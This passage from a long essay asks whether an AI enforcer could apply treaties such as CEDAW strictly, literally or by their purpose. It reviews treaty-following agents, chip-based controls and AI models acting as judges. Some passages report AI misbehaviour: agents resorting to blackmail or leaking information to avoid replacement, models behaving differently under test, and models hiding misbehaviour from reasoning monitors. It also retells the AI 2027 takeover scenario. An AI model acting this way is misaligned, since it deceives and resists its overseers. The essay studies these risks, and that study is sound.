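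In Jauns.lv's *Не хотели принимать, но не будем отменять*, Kulbergs says the convention has not significantly changed daily life in Latvia, so strict enforcement is an unlikely reason for wanting to leave it. Governments also leave treaties because of what the treaties seem to stand for, and looser enforcement would not have prevented that.

### Governments that stayed

In *Hirst v. United Kingdom* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain's blanket ban on voting by convicted prisoners violated the right to free elections, the text of which does not mention prisoners. In 2011 the House of Commons voted 234 to 22 to keep the ban, and successive governments consulted and delayed. At the end of 2017, ministers offered to let prisoners vote while on temporary release, a change they expected to affect about 100 of more than 80,000 prisoners. The committee of European governments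 that supervises the court's judgments accepted this and closed the case in 2018.

This was token compliance, but the court had also softened its position. In 2012 it upheld an Italian law that took the vote only from people with longer sentences, and it awarded no compensation to the British prisoners who brought follow-up cases. Scotland later went further than the UK government and let prisoners serving a year or less vote in Scottish elections.

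On migration, European governments have asked for rights to be interpreted more narrowly. The European Convention on Human Rights has no article on deportation, but the court has long held that a state may not send people to a country where they face a real risk of torture, and that deporting someone may violate the right to family life. In May 2025 the leaders of nine countries, including Denmark, Italy and Poland, complained in an open letter that this case law made it too hard to expel foreign criminals. By December, 27 of the 46 members had backed a statement asking for narrower readings of both rights. All 46 agreed to prepare a political declaration for a meeting in Moldova in May 2026.

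Such a declaration cannot amend the convention, though it may influence how judges interpret it. *Populism and International Human Rights Institutions* (Helfer, 2020) recommends "circumspection in interpretation" as one of four ways for human rights bodies to survive hostile governments. That caution might keep member states from leaving, but people facing deportation would suffer if judges protected them less for that reason.

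Other governments have complied. In 1979 the European court ruled that Belgium's laws discriminated against children born outside marriage, although the convention's drafters had probably never intended to ban such laws. Belgium changed its family and inheritance law in 1987. Britain lifted its ban on gay people in the armed forces within months of losing a case in 1999. Like Jamaica, both governments faced a commitment that had grown since they joined, but neither left the convention.

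### How often governments leave

Withdrawals are better known than reforms such as Belgium's change to its inheritance law, which few people outside the country remember. But completed withdrawals are rare relative to the number of members. The figures below are approximate and run to May 2026.

| Treaty or procedure | States that have joined | States that left and stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| International Criminal Court | 127 | 2: Burundi, the Philippines |
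| Complaints under the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | 118 | 3: Belarus, Jamaica, Trinidad and Tobago |
| Istanbul Convention | 39 | 1: Turkey |
| European Convention on Human Rights | 47 | None by choice; Russia's membership ended after its expulsion from the Council of Europe in 2022 |

Many exits are also temporary. Helfer notes that Greece left the European system under its military government and returned once democracy was restored, and that Peru returned to the Inter-American Court in 2001 after President Alberto Fujimori fell from power. South Africa and Gambia gave notice in 2016 that they would leave the International Criminal Court, but both cancelled their notices within months.

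But these counts make strict enforcement look safer than it is, because most members have never faced it on a matter their leaders cared about. The few that have faced it have left much more often, as in the Caribbean. Some of those that stayed could obstruct enforcement. Kenya's parliament voted to leave the International Criminal Court in 2013, when President Uhuru Kenyatta was awaiting trial there, but the government never gave notice. The prosecutor dropped the case the next year, blaming interference with witnesses and the government's failure to hand over evidence.

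## What would an AI enforcer change?

The tactics that the prosecutor blamed for the collapse of the Kenyatta case should not work against an AI enforcer. The second premise of the argument being tested is the broader claim that such an enforcer would end the expectation of weak enforcement that governments relied on when they joined.

Whether an AI enforcer would change anything depends on what it can observe and whom it can act on. In one design, a state's own AI agents refuse to break its treaties. In another, many states jointly control a system that acts on each of them from outside. Researchers developed both ideas mainly for agreements about AI, so applying them to CEDAW takes some guesswork.

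### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, assumes that governments will soon use AI agents for much of their work, including logistics, trade and intelligence. Its main concern is the "henchman", an agent that serves its government loyally and ignores the law. Human officials sometimes refuse an illegal order or leak it to the press, and some fear prosecution if the government falls. A henchman would be much less likely to refuse or leak, and would have no career to lose. Other states would therefore find it hard to trust a government that used such agents, even one that meant to keep its word.

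A treaty-following agent would instead check its instructions against a designated text, the "AI-guiding treaty". It might do so in five steps:

1. It looks for ways in which its goal, or a step towards that goal, might breach the treaty.
2. It finds the relevant provision and works out the plausible readings.
3. If the text is unclear, it consults other international law or the rulings of an arbitral body that the parties have chosen.
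4. It estimates how likely the action is to be a breach, and compares the answer with the level of legal risk the parties have accepted.
5. If the risk is too high, it refuses, and may suggest another way to reach the goal.

The article claims that states could then conclude agreements they cannot reach today. Governments often resist arms treaties because inspectors might learn too much, and inspectors would have less to do if a state's AI agents could not break the treaty. A state far ahead in AI might also promise to share the benefits with other states, which would otherwise have to rely on its generosity once it no longer needed them. Agents built to carry out the transfers would make that promise easier to believe. But the parties would still have to check that each side was running the agents it had promised, so some inspection would shift from states' conduct to their software.

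The article leaves human rights treaties and other existing agreements to later work, on the grounds that the idea is unlikely to succeed there if it fails for treaties written with AI agents in mind. CEDAW would be a hard case because an agent's refusal to act works best for enforcing prohibitions. An agent in a passport office could refuse an instruction to turn down a child whose mother is a citizen and whose father is not, but it couldn't repeal the nationality law. CEDAW also requires states to change discriminatory laws, and a parliament breaches that duty by doing nothing, so there is no instruction for an agent to refuse. The government could also give the passport office back to human clerks.

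### Rules built into chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each advanced AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that can monitor everything going in and out. If anyone tampers with the enclosure, the device wipes its secret keys and can permanently disable itself. The second processor can confirm facts about how people use the chip without revealing the details, and it can block uses that break a set of rules. The paper presents this as a substitute for a trusted third party, since the major powers are unlikely to agree on one.

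In a companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that states could share control of the rules if each chip accepted a new rule only with the digital signatures of all or most of them. No government could then suddenly rewrite the rules for itself or drop out. A state able to make its own chips could still leave by producing some without the mechanism, but slowly enough to give the others time to react. To guard against hidden flaws, two rival blocs could each supply a processor for every device, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed.

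Yet Aarne and Petrie think a milder version, in which the chips only verify what states are doing, would probably be more stable. If one state found a way around the built-in rules and refused to sign any fix, it could ignore the rules while every other state was still bound by them. With verification alone, the others could respond at once by abandoning the agreement too.

Their case for stability also depends on fear of catastrophe. In their simple model of a race between two powers, both keep the agreement if they see at least a 10 per cent chance that an uncontrolled race would end in catastrophe. This assumes that breaking the agreement first gives no more than a 75 per cent chance of winning, and that victory is worth only moderately more to them than the present balance of power. CEDAW lacks this source of stability, because no government expects a catastrophe if its neighbour breaks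 it.

The chips would also be poor at detecting most human rights abuses. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that when someone uses a chip to find flaws in a computer system, the chip cannot detect whether they mean to repair the flaws or exploit them. It would be even less able to detect whether a judge had treated a wife fairly. The proposal is more useful as a model of how states might control an enforcer together. It also suggests a penalty, since a system that licensed a country's chips could switch some of them off after a breach. But Aarne and Petrie want states to confine the system to genuine threats to international security, which would presumably rule out using it to punish discrimination.

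### Institutions that keep their purpose

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AI systems that can do everything humans can would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue chosen values for millions of years. Digital copies could preserve the values without error. The institution would have no human staff with ambitions of their own, and for a difficult decision it could start a fresh copy of the original system or take a majority vote among many copies. If most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and let it defend itself, it could watch potential rivals closely enough to stop them. One of their examples is an institution that enforces a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction.

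They claim only that this is feasible, and they assume that someone has already learned to give AI systems the intended goals reliably. They also allow for institutions that change only when particular people decide they should, so the founders could let the member states make amendments. At the other extreme, an institution might forbid any line of thought that could shift its values. Under such an enforcer, the Committee's 1992 conclusion that CEDAW covers violence against women might never have taken effect.

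*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, puts a similar idea into fiction. It is a forecast rather than a recommendation. In the "race" ending, one of two, the United States and China agree to replace their AI systems with a common successor that will keep the peace between them. It runs on hardware that can run nothing else, and no human can order it to break the treaty. But the two systems that design it secretly give it their own goals, and it later kills almost everyone.

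### Which slack would go?

The two designs would affect the five places of slack differently. The table shows how, if both work as intended and the common enforcer can access each state's records.

| Where the slack lies | A state's own treaty-following agents | A common enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Reservations | Remain; each agent applies the version its state accepted | Remain, if the enforcer must honour them |
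| Vague wording | Remains, though agents could work with longer and more precise texts | Remains in the text, but the enforcer has to settle on a meaning |
| Interpretation | Shrinks if the parties test the agents together; otherwise each agent may favour its own state | Ends, because one reading applies to every party |
| Weak detection and sanction | Shrinks for work that agents do; human officials are as hard to watch as before | Mostly ends |
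| Plain non-compliance | Ends for actions that agents can refuse | Becomes costly, but continues where a state cannot comply |

A common enforcer would change detection the most. The Committee reads a state's report every few years and stops meeting when the money runs out. The enforcer could read every court judgment and rejected application on the day an official issued it. It would have no backlog and no allies to protect, so delay, bribery and selective prosecution could largely disappear.

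An AI enforcer would still miss some breaches. When a man beats his wife and she tells nobody, there is no official record for it to read. To find out, the enforcer would have to watch or listen inside people's homes, intruding on the privacy that the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects. States that cared about privacy would have a good reason to deny it that access, and states that wanted to hide abuses could give the same reason.

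Reservations, vague drafting and refusal to join are harder to remove because governments create them before there is anything to enforce. *Treaty-Following AI* treats reservations as manageable if each agent knows which terms apply to its state, and leaves open when states should be free to reserve or withdraw. If an enforcer had to honour Saudi Arabia's reservation on children's nationality, it could do nothing about the issue there, even with flawless evidence. AI systems could also handle treaties far longer than any diplomat would read, with separate duties for particular places and circumstances. But when governments choose vague words because they disagree, as Italy's parties did over marriage, a longer treaty only adds points of disagreement.

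The second premise is therefore right about a common enforcer with good access, at least for duties whose breach leaves a record. It is only partly right about treaty-following agents, because each government would still decide which jobs to give them. Neither design would reduce the slack that governments write into the terms, and governments would probably write in more if they lost the other kinds.

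### When full enforcement does harm

Economists doubted the value of full enforcement long before anyone could attempt it. Stigler (1970) argued in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* that it costs too much. He also pointed out that minor crimes should carry lighter penalties than serious ones, because a thief who will lose a hand for taking five dollars may as well take five thousand. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, counted the harm done by punishment as a loss to society, along with the cost of catching offenders.

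An AI enforcer might make breaches very easy to detect, but punishing them would still do harm. If it responded to the Taliban's decrees by cutting off Afghanistan's trade, Afghan women would go hungry too. If it imposed the same penalty for a late report as for closing girls' schools, a government that was already late would face no further penalty for closing them. Even an enforcer that detected every breach would have to decide which ones to punish, and how severely.

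The objections in *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) are more political. Officials have always had limited time and attention, so they catch only some offences. Kolt expects that AI agents could make "perfect enforcement" possible for the first time, and that this would probably worsen people's relationship with the law.

He fears above all that people could no longer resist unjust laws by disobeying them. AI agents might, for instance, police online conversation ruthlessly. An enforcer of CEDAW would act against governments, but CEDAW makes governments responsible for discrimination by private persons and companies. A government that was certain to be penalized for every breach would therefore have good reason to watch its own people closely.

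Kolt also thinks perfect enforcement could obstruct legal reform, because people who challenge a law might face punishment before a court can hear them. States, too, sometimes try out reforms by breaking treaties. Canada legalised cannabis in 2018 although it belonged to UN drug treaties that allow the drug only for medical and scientific use. Other countries can now learn from the results, but a strict enforcer of those treaties would have prevented the experiment. In *The Future of the Internet*, Zittrain (2008) had a similar worry about technology that stops people from breaking rules, and he saw some value in the gap between a law's wording and its application. Treaty-following agents would close that gap by preventing violations, and a rule that nobody can break may never come before a judge who could find it unjust.

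The people who control such a system would gain a great deal of power. Kolt's examples are companies that tell their agents to ignore certain laws and authoritarian governments that use agents against dissenters, and he adds that agents might escape human control. For an AI enforcer, the problem comes from its independence. If one government can switch it off, that government can threaten to do so, but if nobody can, nobody can correct its mistakes. Requiring many states to agree before anyone changes or stops it would be a reasonable compromise, but if the agreement had to be unanimous, the state that gained most from a mistake could block the correction.

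### What strict enforcement might cure

These objections compare perfect enforcement with a tolerant system, but the present system is not equally tolerant of everyone. Until 2022, every person the International Criminal Court had publicly charged was African. An enforcer that acted on every breach could not single out the weak, and governments could no longer dismiss criticism by pointing to an ally that had escaped it. This argument is strong if powerful states submit to the enforcer. The United States has joined neither CEDAW nor the court, and an enforcer whose authority depended on states' consent would have no authority over a state that had not given it.

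If enforcement were certain, governments might also give up rules they do not intend to follow. In his 1869 inaugural address, President Ulysses Grant said he knew no better way to get bad laws repealed than to enforce them strictly. Goldstein (1960), in *Police Discretion Not to Invoke the Criminal Process*, objected to police officers quietly deciding which crimes to overlook, because elected legislators should make changes to the criminal law. By the same reasoning, a government that does not intend to end discrimination in religious family law should have to say so and defend its position.

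However, a legislature can repeal its own law in a week, while the parties to CEDAW are still waiting for their 1995 amendment on the Committee's meeting time to take effect. Treaties would first have to be much easier to revise if states wanted strict enforcement to remove rules they did not mean.

### Incorruptible by assumption

All of this assumes an incorruptible enforcer, which nobody yet knows how to build. *Treaty-Following AI* acknowledges that common training methods encourage models to agree with their users, so an agent might favour a reading of the treaty that suits its own government. Its written reasoning might not reveal this. When the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis tested AI models on customary international law, the models described the correct method and then failed to use it. Kolt adds that models often recognise tests and behave differently during them,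 which makes good results hard to trust.

However, in tests that *Treaty-Following AI* cites, leading AI agents resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information, often against direct orders, when they faced replacement by an updated version or when the company they worked for changed direction. Training can also make such behaviour harder to spot. When researchers penalised models for open misbehaviour in their written reasoning, the models learned to leave out the signs of it.

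The second premise is about what governments expect, so it holds only if they also believe that the enforcer is incorruptible. A government that thought it could fool the system might ratify as casually as before and discover its mistake only later, as Pinochet did. A government that suspected a rival of building in a back door might stay out, even if it was willing to treat women equally.

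## What happens if agreed values are applied to the letter?

Even a government that fully trusted an enforcer would want to know how it interpreted the treaty. Under the Vienna Convention, interpreting a treaty means considering its context and purpose as well as its words, so states that wanted a literal enforcer would have to tell it to consider only the words. An enforcer that applied CEDAW this way would find breaches in nearly every country, including prosperous democracies, and would still allow some serious harm.

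### CEDAW clause by clause

Under article 2, the parties must pursue their policy against discrimination "without delay". The Committee takes this to rule out deliberately gradual reform. Japan ratified the convention in 1985 but let girls marry at 16, two years younger than boys, until 2022. Nepal ratified in 1991 without reservations, yet its 2015 constitution still makes it harder for mothers than for fathers to pass on citizenship. Both look like delay, but the article literally requires only that states pursue a policy without delay. A government that published an equality plan in its first week and is still pursuing it forty years later has arguably complied with that wording.

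Article 2(f) more specifically requires states to take appropriate measures to "modify or abolish" discriminatory laws, customs and practices. Sierra Leone, which also joined without reservations, had not outlawed female genital cutting by mid-2025. British law lets private clubs admit only men, and a few London clubs still do. Female genital cutting is far more serious, but both are discriminatory practices, and article 2(f) has no exception for minor ones.

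Whether other practices are breaches depends on what counts as discrimination. Austria, Finland, South Korea and Switzerland conscript only men. Article 1 covers a distinction based on sex only if it impairs women's rights, so a literal enforcer would have to look for harm to women. It could have found some in South Korea, where men who had served got extra marks in exams for public jobs until the Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 1999. But under article 15 women must have "equality with men before the law", and equality is usually mutual. On that wording, exempting women may also be a breach.

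Pension ages raise the same difficulty. Poland lets women draw a state pension at 60 and men at 65. Many women welcome this, though stopping work five years earlier leaves them with smaller pensions. Whether the rule impairs their rights depends on how the enforcer weighs money against free time, which article 1 doesn't specify.

Article 5(a), on stereotyped roles, has the widest reach, because it aims to eliminate "all other practices" based on them. In 2000 the Committee criticised Belarus for reviving Mothers' Day and an award for mothers, because it thought both encouraged women's traditional roles. Belarus could ignore the criticism, but an enforcer that took the same view would have grounds to act against most countries, since most celebrate Mothers' Day.

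Ireland's constitution contains a passage praising the support that woman gives the state "by her life within the home". In March 2024 the government asked voters to replace it, and about 74 per cent of them voted no. Holding a referendum may count as an appropriate measure, in which case Ireland complied even though the proposal failed. If it doesn't, the enforcer would have to hold that a government must change its constitution against its voters' wishes.

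The duty to provide paid maternity leave, in article 11(2)(b), looks easier to check. Papua New Guinea joined in 1995 without reservations, but decades later women working for private companies there still had no national right to paid leave. In 2014 the Committee found that the Netherlands had broken the same clause. The Dutch government had abolished a public scheme for self-employed women in 2004, and private insurers could make new customers wait two years before covering a birth. The government later paid compensation.

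Yet the clause sets no length for the leave and no rate of pay. A state that gave new mothers one week at a tenth of their wages would still meet the literal requirement to introduce maternity leave with pay. The International Labour Organization's maternity convention of 2000 requires at least 14 weeks of leave, normally paid at two-thirds of earnings or more.

Article 16(1) gives husbands and wives "the same rights and responsibilities" during marriage and when it ends. Indonesia made no reservation to it but plainly breaches it, because its 1974 marriage law makes the husband head of the family and lets a man take a second wife with a court's permission. Japan requires married couples to share one surname, and in about 95 per cent of marriages it is the husband's. The law is neutral on its face, but article 16(1)(g) includes a right to choose a family name, and one spouse in every couple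 has to give up theirs. In 2024 the Committee asked Japan for the fourth time to change the law.

The Philippines has long denied divorce to most couples. An abused wife cannot divorce her husband, and he cannot divorce her, so they have the same rights at the dissolution of the marriage. A literal enforcer might accept this but object to Japan's rules on married couples' surnames.

### Any propaganda for war

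Under article 20(1) of the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, "Any propaganda for war shall be prohibited by law." More than a dozen states, most of them Western democracies, have filed reservations or statements about article 20, chiefly to protect free speech. Japan filed none and has no specific offence of war propaganda, so it would be in breach at once if the clause were applied to the letter.

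Russia would do better, because its criminal code bans public calls for a war of aggression and the clause requires only a prohibition by law. Since 2022, Russian courts have jailed people for criticising the invasion of Ukraine while state television has promoted it. But Ukraine's appeals to its own citizens to fight could count as propaganda for war in the ordinary sense. The Human Rights Committee said in 1983 that the clause does not cover self-defence, but it relied on the UN Charter to interpret the clause, which a strictly literal enforcer could not do.

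### When two rights collide

Some disputes involve two clear clauses. For most of its history, the SGP, a small orthodox Protestant party in the Netherlands, did not let women stand for election. CEDAW requires states to make women eligible for all elected bodies on equal terms with men. The covenant protects freedom of religion and association, and lets states limit them where "necessary" to protect the rights of others.

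In December 2007, two Dutch courts reached opposite conclusions about the SGP within about two weeks. The Council of State let the party keep its public subsidy, giving great weight to the party's freedom. An appeals court in The Hague held that the government had to act against the party's exclusion of women. The Supreme Court agreed with the appeals court in 2010, and the party opened its candidate lists to women in 2013.

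Both sets of judges knew what the words meant, but they disagreed about how much it matters if a party with two of the 150 seats in parliament refuses to nominate women when other parties will. Even a more intelligent reader could not settle that from the definitions of the words. For a literal enforcer to decide such cases, states would have to rank the rights in advance, which they have avoided doing for as long as there have been human rights treaties.

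### Keeping the words and defeating the aim

Literal application can be strict or lenient depending on a treaty's wording, though people often confuse it with strict application. A literal enforcer would hold states strictly to CEDAW where it requires identical rights, but could be very lenient where it requires "all appropriate measures". A ministry that prints a leaflet on domestic violence has taken a measure. The word "all" suggests that it must do more, but "appropriate" lets it argue that further measures would have been unsuitable.

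Governments and parties can also obey a precise rule in a way that defeats its purpose. In 2009, Mexico's parties nominated enough women to meet the legal gender quota for lower-house candidates. Soon after taking office, at least eight of the women who had won seats asked for leave, and their male substitutes took over. In 2011, Mexico's electoral court closed the loophole by requiring that a woman's substitute also be a woman.

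Equality rules have this kind of loophole because a government can meet them by giving the better-off group less. Britain equalised its state pension ages largely by making women wait longer. Women born in the 1950s complained that they had lost years of income, but in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that giving them the same pension age as men did not discriminate against them.

Most people would not judge these cases by the words alone. *The letter versus the spirit of the law* (Garcia, Chen and Gordon, 2014) reports experiments showing that people can hold someone culpable for violating the spirit of a law even when he has not broken its letter. A literal enforcer would therefore sometimes clear governments that the public thought guilty, which would probably hurt its reputation.

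*Treaty-Following AI* raises the related worry that states, or AI agents working for them, will exploit loopholes in treaties. A capable agent could compare every clause of CEDAW with every national statute and propose the least demanding law that satisfied the treaty's wording. Human lawyers do this too, but slowly and for a fee. If the enforcer could not look beyond the text, it would have to accept whatever the agent found, so the states with the best agents would have the weakest obligations.

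### One speed limit and 52 programs

Even a numerical rule needs interpretation. In an experiment published in 2013, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues asked 52 programmers to automate speed limit enforcement. Each programmer received the speed record of a Toyota Prius and the limits along its route. The researchers told one group to implement "the letter of the law" and gave another a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had reviewed, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013).

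Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the programmers, working separately, wrote programs that issued very different numbers of tickets for the same hour-long commute, from none to one for every sensor reading above the speed limit. Under the strictest approach, the driver could get more than 500 tickets for one trip. The specification reduced this variation but did not eliminate it.

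Part of the disagreement was over what counts as one offence. If a car stays above the speed limit for a minute and the sensor takes 60 readings, the driver may have committed 60 offences or one. Legislators did not need to settle this when a police officer took a single reading with a radar gun. The programmers also had to decide whether to tolerate small excesses, such as when the car drifted over the limit on hills with its cruise control set exactly at the limit.

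Afterwards, the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All said no except one, who said yes if she could write in a secret exemption for herself, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013).

The students went wrong because the rule left the choice open, not because they lacked legal training. A superintelligent enforcer of CEDAW would know far more law than they did, but it would still have to choose how to count breaches. A nationality law that discriminates against mothers could be one breach, one for every year it stays in force, or one for every child it leaves without papers. If penalties depend on the count, they would differ enormously depending on which method the enforcer chose.

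Sometimes people change a rule so that a machine can apply it. Major League Baseball's rule book defines the strike zone, the space over the plate that a pitch must pass through to count as a strike, according to the batter's stance. The league's automated system instead uses a flat rectangle scaled to the batter's height. *Inside Baseball* (2026) identifies a deliberate gap between the clear written rule and its automated enforcement, even though the algorithm's call is final. Anyone who translated CEDAW into a form that an enforcer could apply would have similar power over what the treaty required, and would use it before the first case arose.

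A clear rule may also have been tolerable only because officials seldom applied it. Van Doren, in *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, suggests that strict laws with limited enforcement might be called "optimal hypocrisy", since the law itself satisfies activists. He was reviewing a study by Browne, Gazze and colleagues, who tested smart meters as a way to enforce watering restrictions in Fresno, California. Residents had lived with the same restrictions for years without much protest. With the meters, the share of households that the city punished rose from 0.1 to 14 per cent, and summer water use fell by 3 per cent, but complaints rose more than tenfold and the city cancelled the scheme.

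### Language models as judges

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, seem better suited to vague treaties than a program that counts speeding offences. Scholars have begun to compare them with human judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The case had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or not, and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it.

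Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran tried and failed to prompt the model to decide more like the judges. In the terms of University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the model was "formalist", meaning it followed the legal rules strictly, while a "realist" judge also responds to considerations such as fairness.

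*Silicon Formalism*, a follow-up by the same two scholars published in February 2026, used a car accident case in which the court had to decide which state's law applied. Some versions supplied a rule, such as applying the law of the place where the accident happened, and others supplied a standard, such as applying the law of the state with the closest connection to the dispute. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time under both. The 61 federal judges who had taken the original test did so about 52 per cent of the time. They did slightly better under the rule, but that difference could have been chance.

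These results count against the assumption that human judges simply apply the law, but they don't establish that the models judge better. A judge who departs from precedent for a sympathetic defendant may be correcting a harsh rule, and Posner and Saran conclude in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) that AI should support human judges rather than replicate them. The experiments also used cases with an answer that the researchers could mark as right, and nobody has such an answer for a treaty phrase like "all appropriate measures".

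Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (December 2025) addresses that harder kind of question. Choi asked models whether words in legal texts covered particular things, and found that the answers changed with the phrasing of the question, the model and the method of extracting an answer. A judge who wanted a certain result could therefore vary these until a model gave it. He also found that the training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant can make its judgements less faithful to how people use words, a serious defect in a system meant to apply ordinary meaning.

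The two sets of findings are compatible, because a model can apply a settled rule with perfect consistency and still interpret an unsettled word inconsistently. CEDAW has many unsettled words, so an enforcer built from models like these would probably be reliable on Indonesia's polygamy law but not on Irish constitutional language.

None of this predicts how a superintelligent system would read a treaty. GPT-4o and GPT-5 are already old models, and a more capable system might stop reacting to irrelevant changes of phrasing. Their formalism may come from their training, and if so, different training could produce a less formalist judge. Even a system that understood what the drafters of CEDAW wanted could still apply only the words if states had instructed it to. Greater intelligence could make its readings more consistent, but states would still have to decide which kind of reading to ask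 for.

### The case for literalism

The main advantage of literal application is predictability. Kieffaber (2025), in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Public Policy*, imagines a new country where human legislators write the laws and a language model applies them. Citizens can describe their plans to the model and learn in advance exactly how it would rule. He argues that textualists, who hold that judges should follow the words of a statute, ought to welcome such a system because the purpose of their method is predictability. A literal enforcer of CEDAW could offer governments the same service. Finland could ask about conscription before joining and enter a reservation if it disliked the answer.

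Literalism also protects what states agreed to. The text Jamaica accepted in 1975 did not mention a limit on time spent on death row, and its government felt cheated when judges in London imposed one. A government that knows an enforcer will not add duties can promise more freely and has less reason to withdraw later.

The last advantage is a check on the enforcer's power. An enforcer with authority over 189 states would be more powerful than any court in history. If it had to justify each ruling from the text, outsiders could check its work against the treaty. An enforcer free to pursue the treaty's aims could defend almost any order as a means to equality. Kolt warns that AI agents could make legal doctrine more centralised and brittle. A mistaken ruling by a single enforcer would apply everywhere at once, but literalism would at least limit mistakes to what the words can mean.

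That range can be wider than governments expect, which weakens the argument from consent. In 2020 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Bostock v. Clayton County* that a 1964 ban on firing people "because of" their sex protects gay and transgender employees. Justice Neil Gorsuch reasoned from the law's wording that an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men, but would keep a woman who is attracted to men, treats him differently because of his sex. Hardly anyone in Congress in 1964 would have expected this ruling. The dissenting justices also claimed to be following the text.

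Article 16(1)(b) of CEDAW gives women and men "the same right freely to choose a spouse". If a man may marry Maria and a woman may not, on one literal reading they do not have the same right, and most parties to CEDAW are in breach. On another, both have the same right to marry someone of the opposite sex. The delegates who adopted the sentence in 1979 almost certainly did not think they were voting on same-sex marriage, but a literal enforcer has to disregard that.

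The enforcer would also have to choose a language. CEDAW's Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish texts are equally authentic, and ordinary meaning can differ between them. Where two versions conflict, the enforcer can't follow both literally, and it can't determine from the wording of either which to prefer.

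## What happens if agreed values are applied according to their purpose?

When a treaty's texts in different languages conflict and the usual methods of interpretation don't remove the conflict, article 33 of the Vienna Convention requires the interpreter to choose the meaning that best reconciles them in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Purposive application extends this approach to every clause. An enforcer using it could have stopped Mexico's political parties from replacing elected women with male substitutes before any court closed the loophole. But it would have to identify a treaty's purpose, and governments joined CEDAW for different reasons.

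### The Vienna rules, step by step

Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention set out how to interpret a treaty. Courts regard them as customary law, which binds states whether or not they joined that convention. An interpreter of CEDAW would have to consider the following:

1. Good faith: the interpreter reads the text honestly and prefers a reading that gives a clause some effect to one that makes it pointless.
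2. Ordinary meaning: the starting point is what the words normally mean.
3. Context: this covers the rest of the treaty, including its preamble, and any related agreements the parties made when they concluded it.
4. Object and purpose: the interpreter reads the words in light of what the treaty is for.
5. Later agreement and practice: the parties may have agreed on a meaning since, either expressly or through the way they apply the treaty.
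6. Other international law: relevant rules that bind the same parties also count.
7. Special meaning: a word has an unusual meaning if the parties intended one.
8. Drafting history: records of the negotiations can confirm a meaning. They can determine it only if the other steps leave it unclear or lead to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result.

An interpreter weighs everything except the drafting history together under a single rule, but the words still come first. Miles, in *Implied Terms in Treaties*, traces this priority to Humphrey Waldock, who drafted the rules for the International Law Commission in the 1960s and held that an interpreter must presume the text expresses what the parties intended. At the Vienna conference in 1968, the American delegate Myres McDougal proposed an open list of factors instead, which did not expressly include the plain meaning of the text. The conference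 decisively rejected it. Interpreters therefore don't have to read a treaty purely literally, but they can't do whatever would best achieve its aims.

Reading a treaty according to its purpose can still add a duty that the text does not state. The Genocide Convention requires states to prevent and punish genocide but does not expressly forbid them to commit it. In Bosnia's case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice held in 2007 that the duty to prevent genocide necessarily implies a duty not to commit it. A literal enforcer could have made a state punish individual killers but could not have held the state itself responsible for the killing.

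Most cases are less clear. The International Court of Justice found by ten votes to four, in its advisory opinion *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), that a 1948 treaty of the International Labour Organization (ILO) protects the right to strike. The treaty has 158 parties and never uses the word "strike", according to the Los Angeles Times' *United Nations’ top court says right to strike is protected* (2026).

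In *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?*, Pradhan (2026) describes how the judges applied the Vienna steps. The treaty lets workers' organisations organise their "activities" and defines such organisations as ones that further or defend workers' interests. The judges concluded that these activities include strikes, and that the treaty's aim of guaranteeing freedom of association supported this reading. They found no later agreement between the parties, and no practice that would establish one, because states disagreed about whether the treaty covered strikes. They then turned to other rules of international law.

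Negotiators deliberately left strikes out of the text, according to Mondaq's *International Court Of Justice Recognizes The Right To Strike*, and employers' groups relied on that history. Orlando Advocate's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* reports that the dissenting judge Xue Hanqin described the opinion as "human rights advocacy rather than treaty interpretation". Pradhan accepts the result but thinks the reasoning should have been based more firmly on what states had consented to. Fourteen experienced judges applied the same rules to the same short text and disagreed. This supports Waldock's remark, quoted by Gupta (2026) in *Can the ILO Interpret Differently?*, that interpretation is "to some extent an art, not an exact science".

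The majority declined to define the right's scope or the conditions for using it. An enforcer could not leave them undefined, because it would have to decide whether a particular government may ban a particular strike by nurses.

### Meanings that grow

In 1972 a court on the Isle of Man, a British dependency, sentenced 15-year-old Anthony Tyrer to three strokes of the birch for assault. Six years later, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the birching was degrading punishment, which the European Convention on Human Rights forbids. The judges called the convention a "living instrument" that they must interpret in light of present-day conditions. British schools were still caning pupils when the government signed the convention in 1950, so the government almost certainly didn't think it was outlawing the birch.

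The CEDAW Committee's 1992 recommendation on violence against women extended the treaty in a similar way. The Committee reasoned that violence directed at a woman because she is a woman, or violence that affects women disproportionately, is discrimination under article 1 because it stops women from enjoying rights such as life and health. In 2005 it applied this reading to Hungary, which had failed to protect a woman from her violent partner. Hungarian law offered her no restraining order, and no shelter could take her disabled child.

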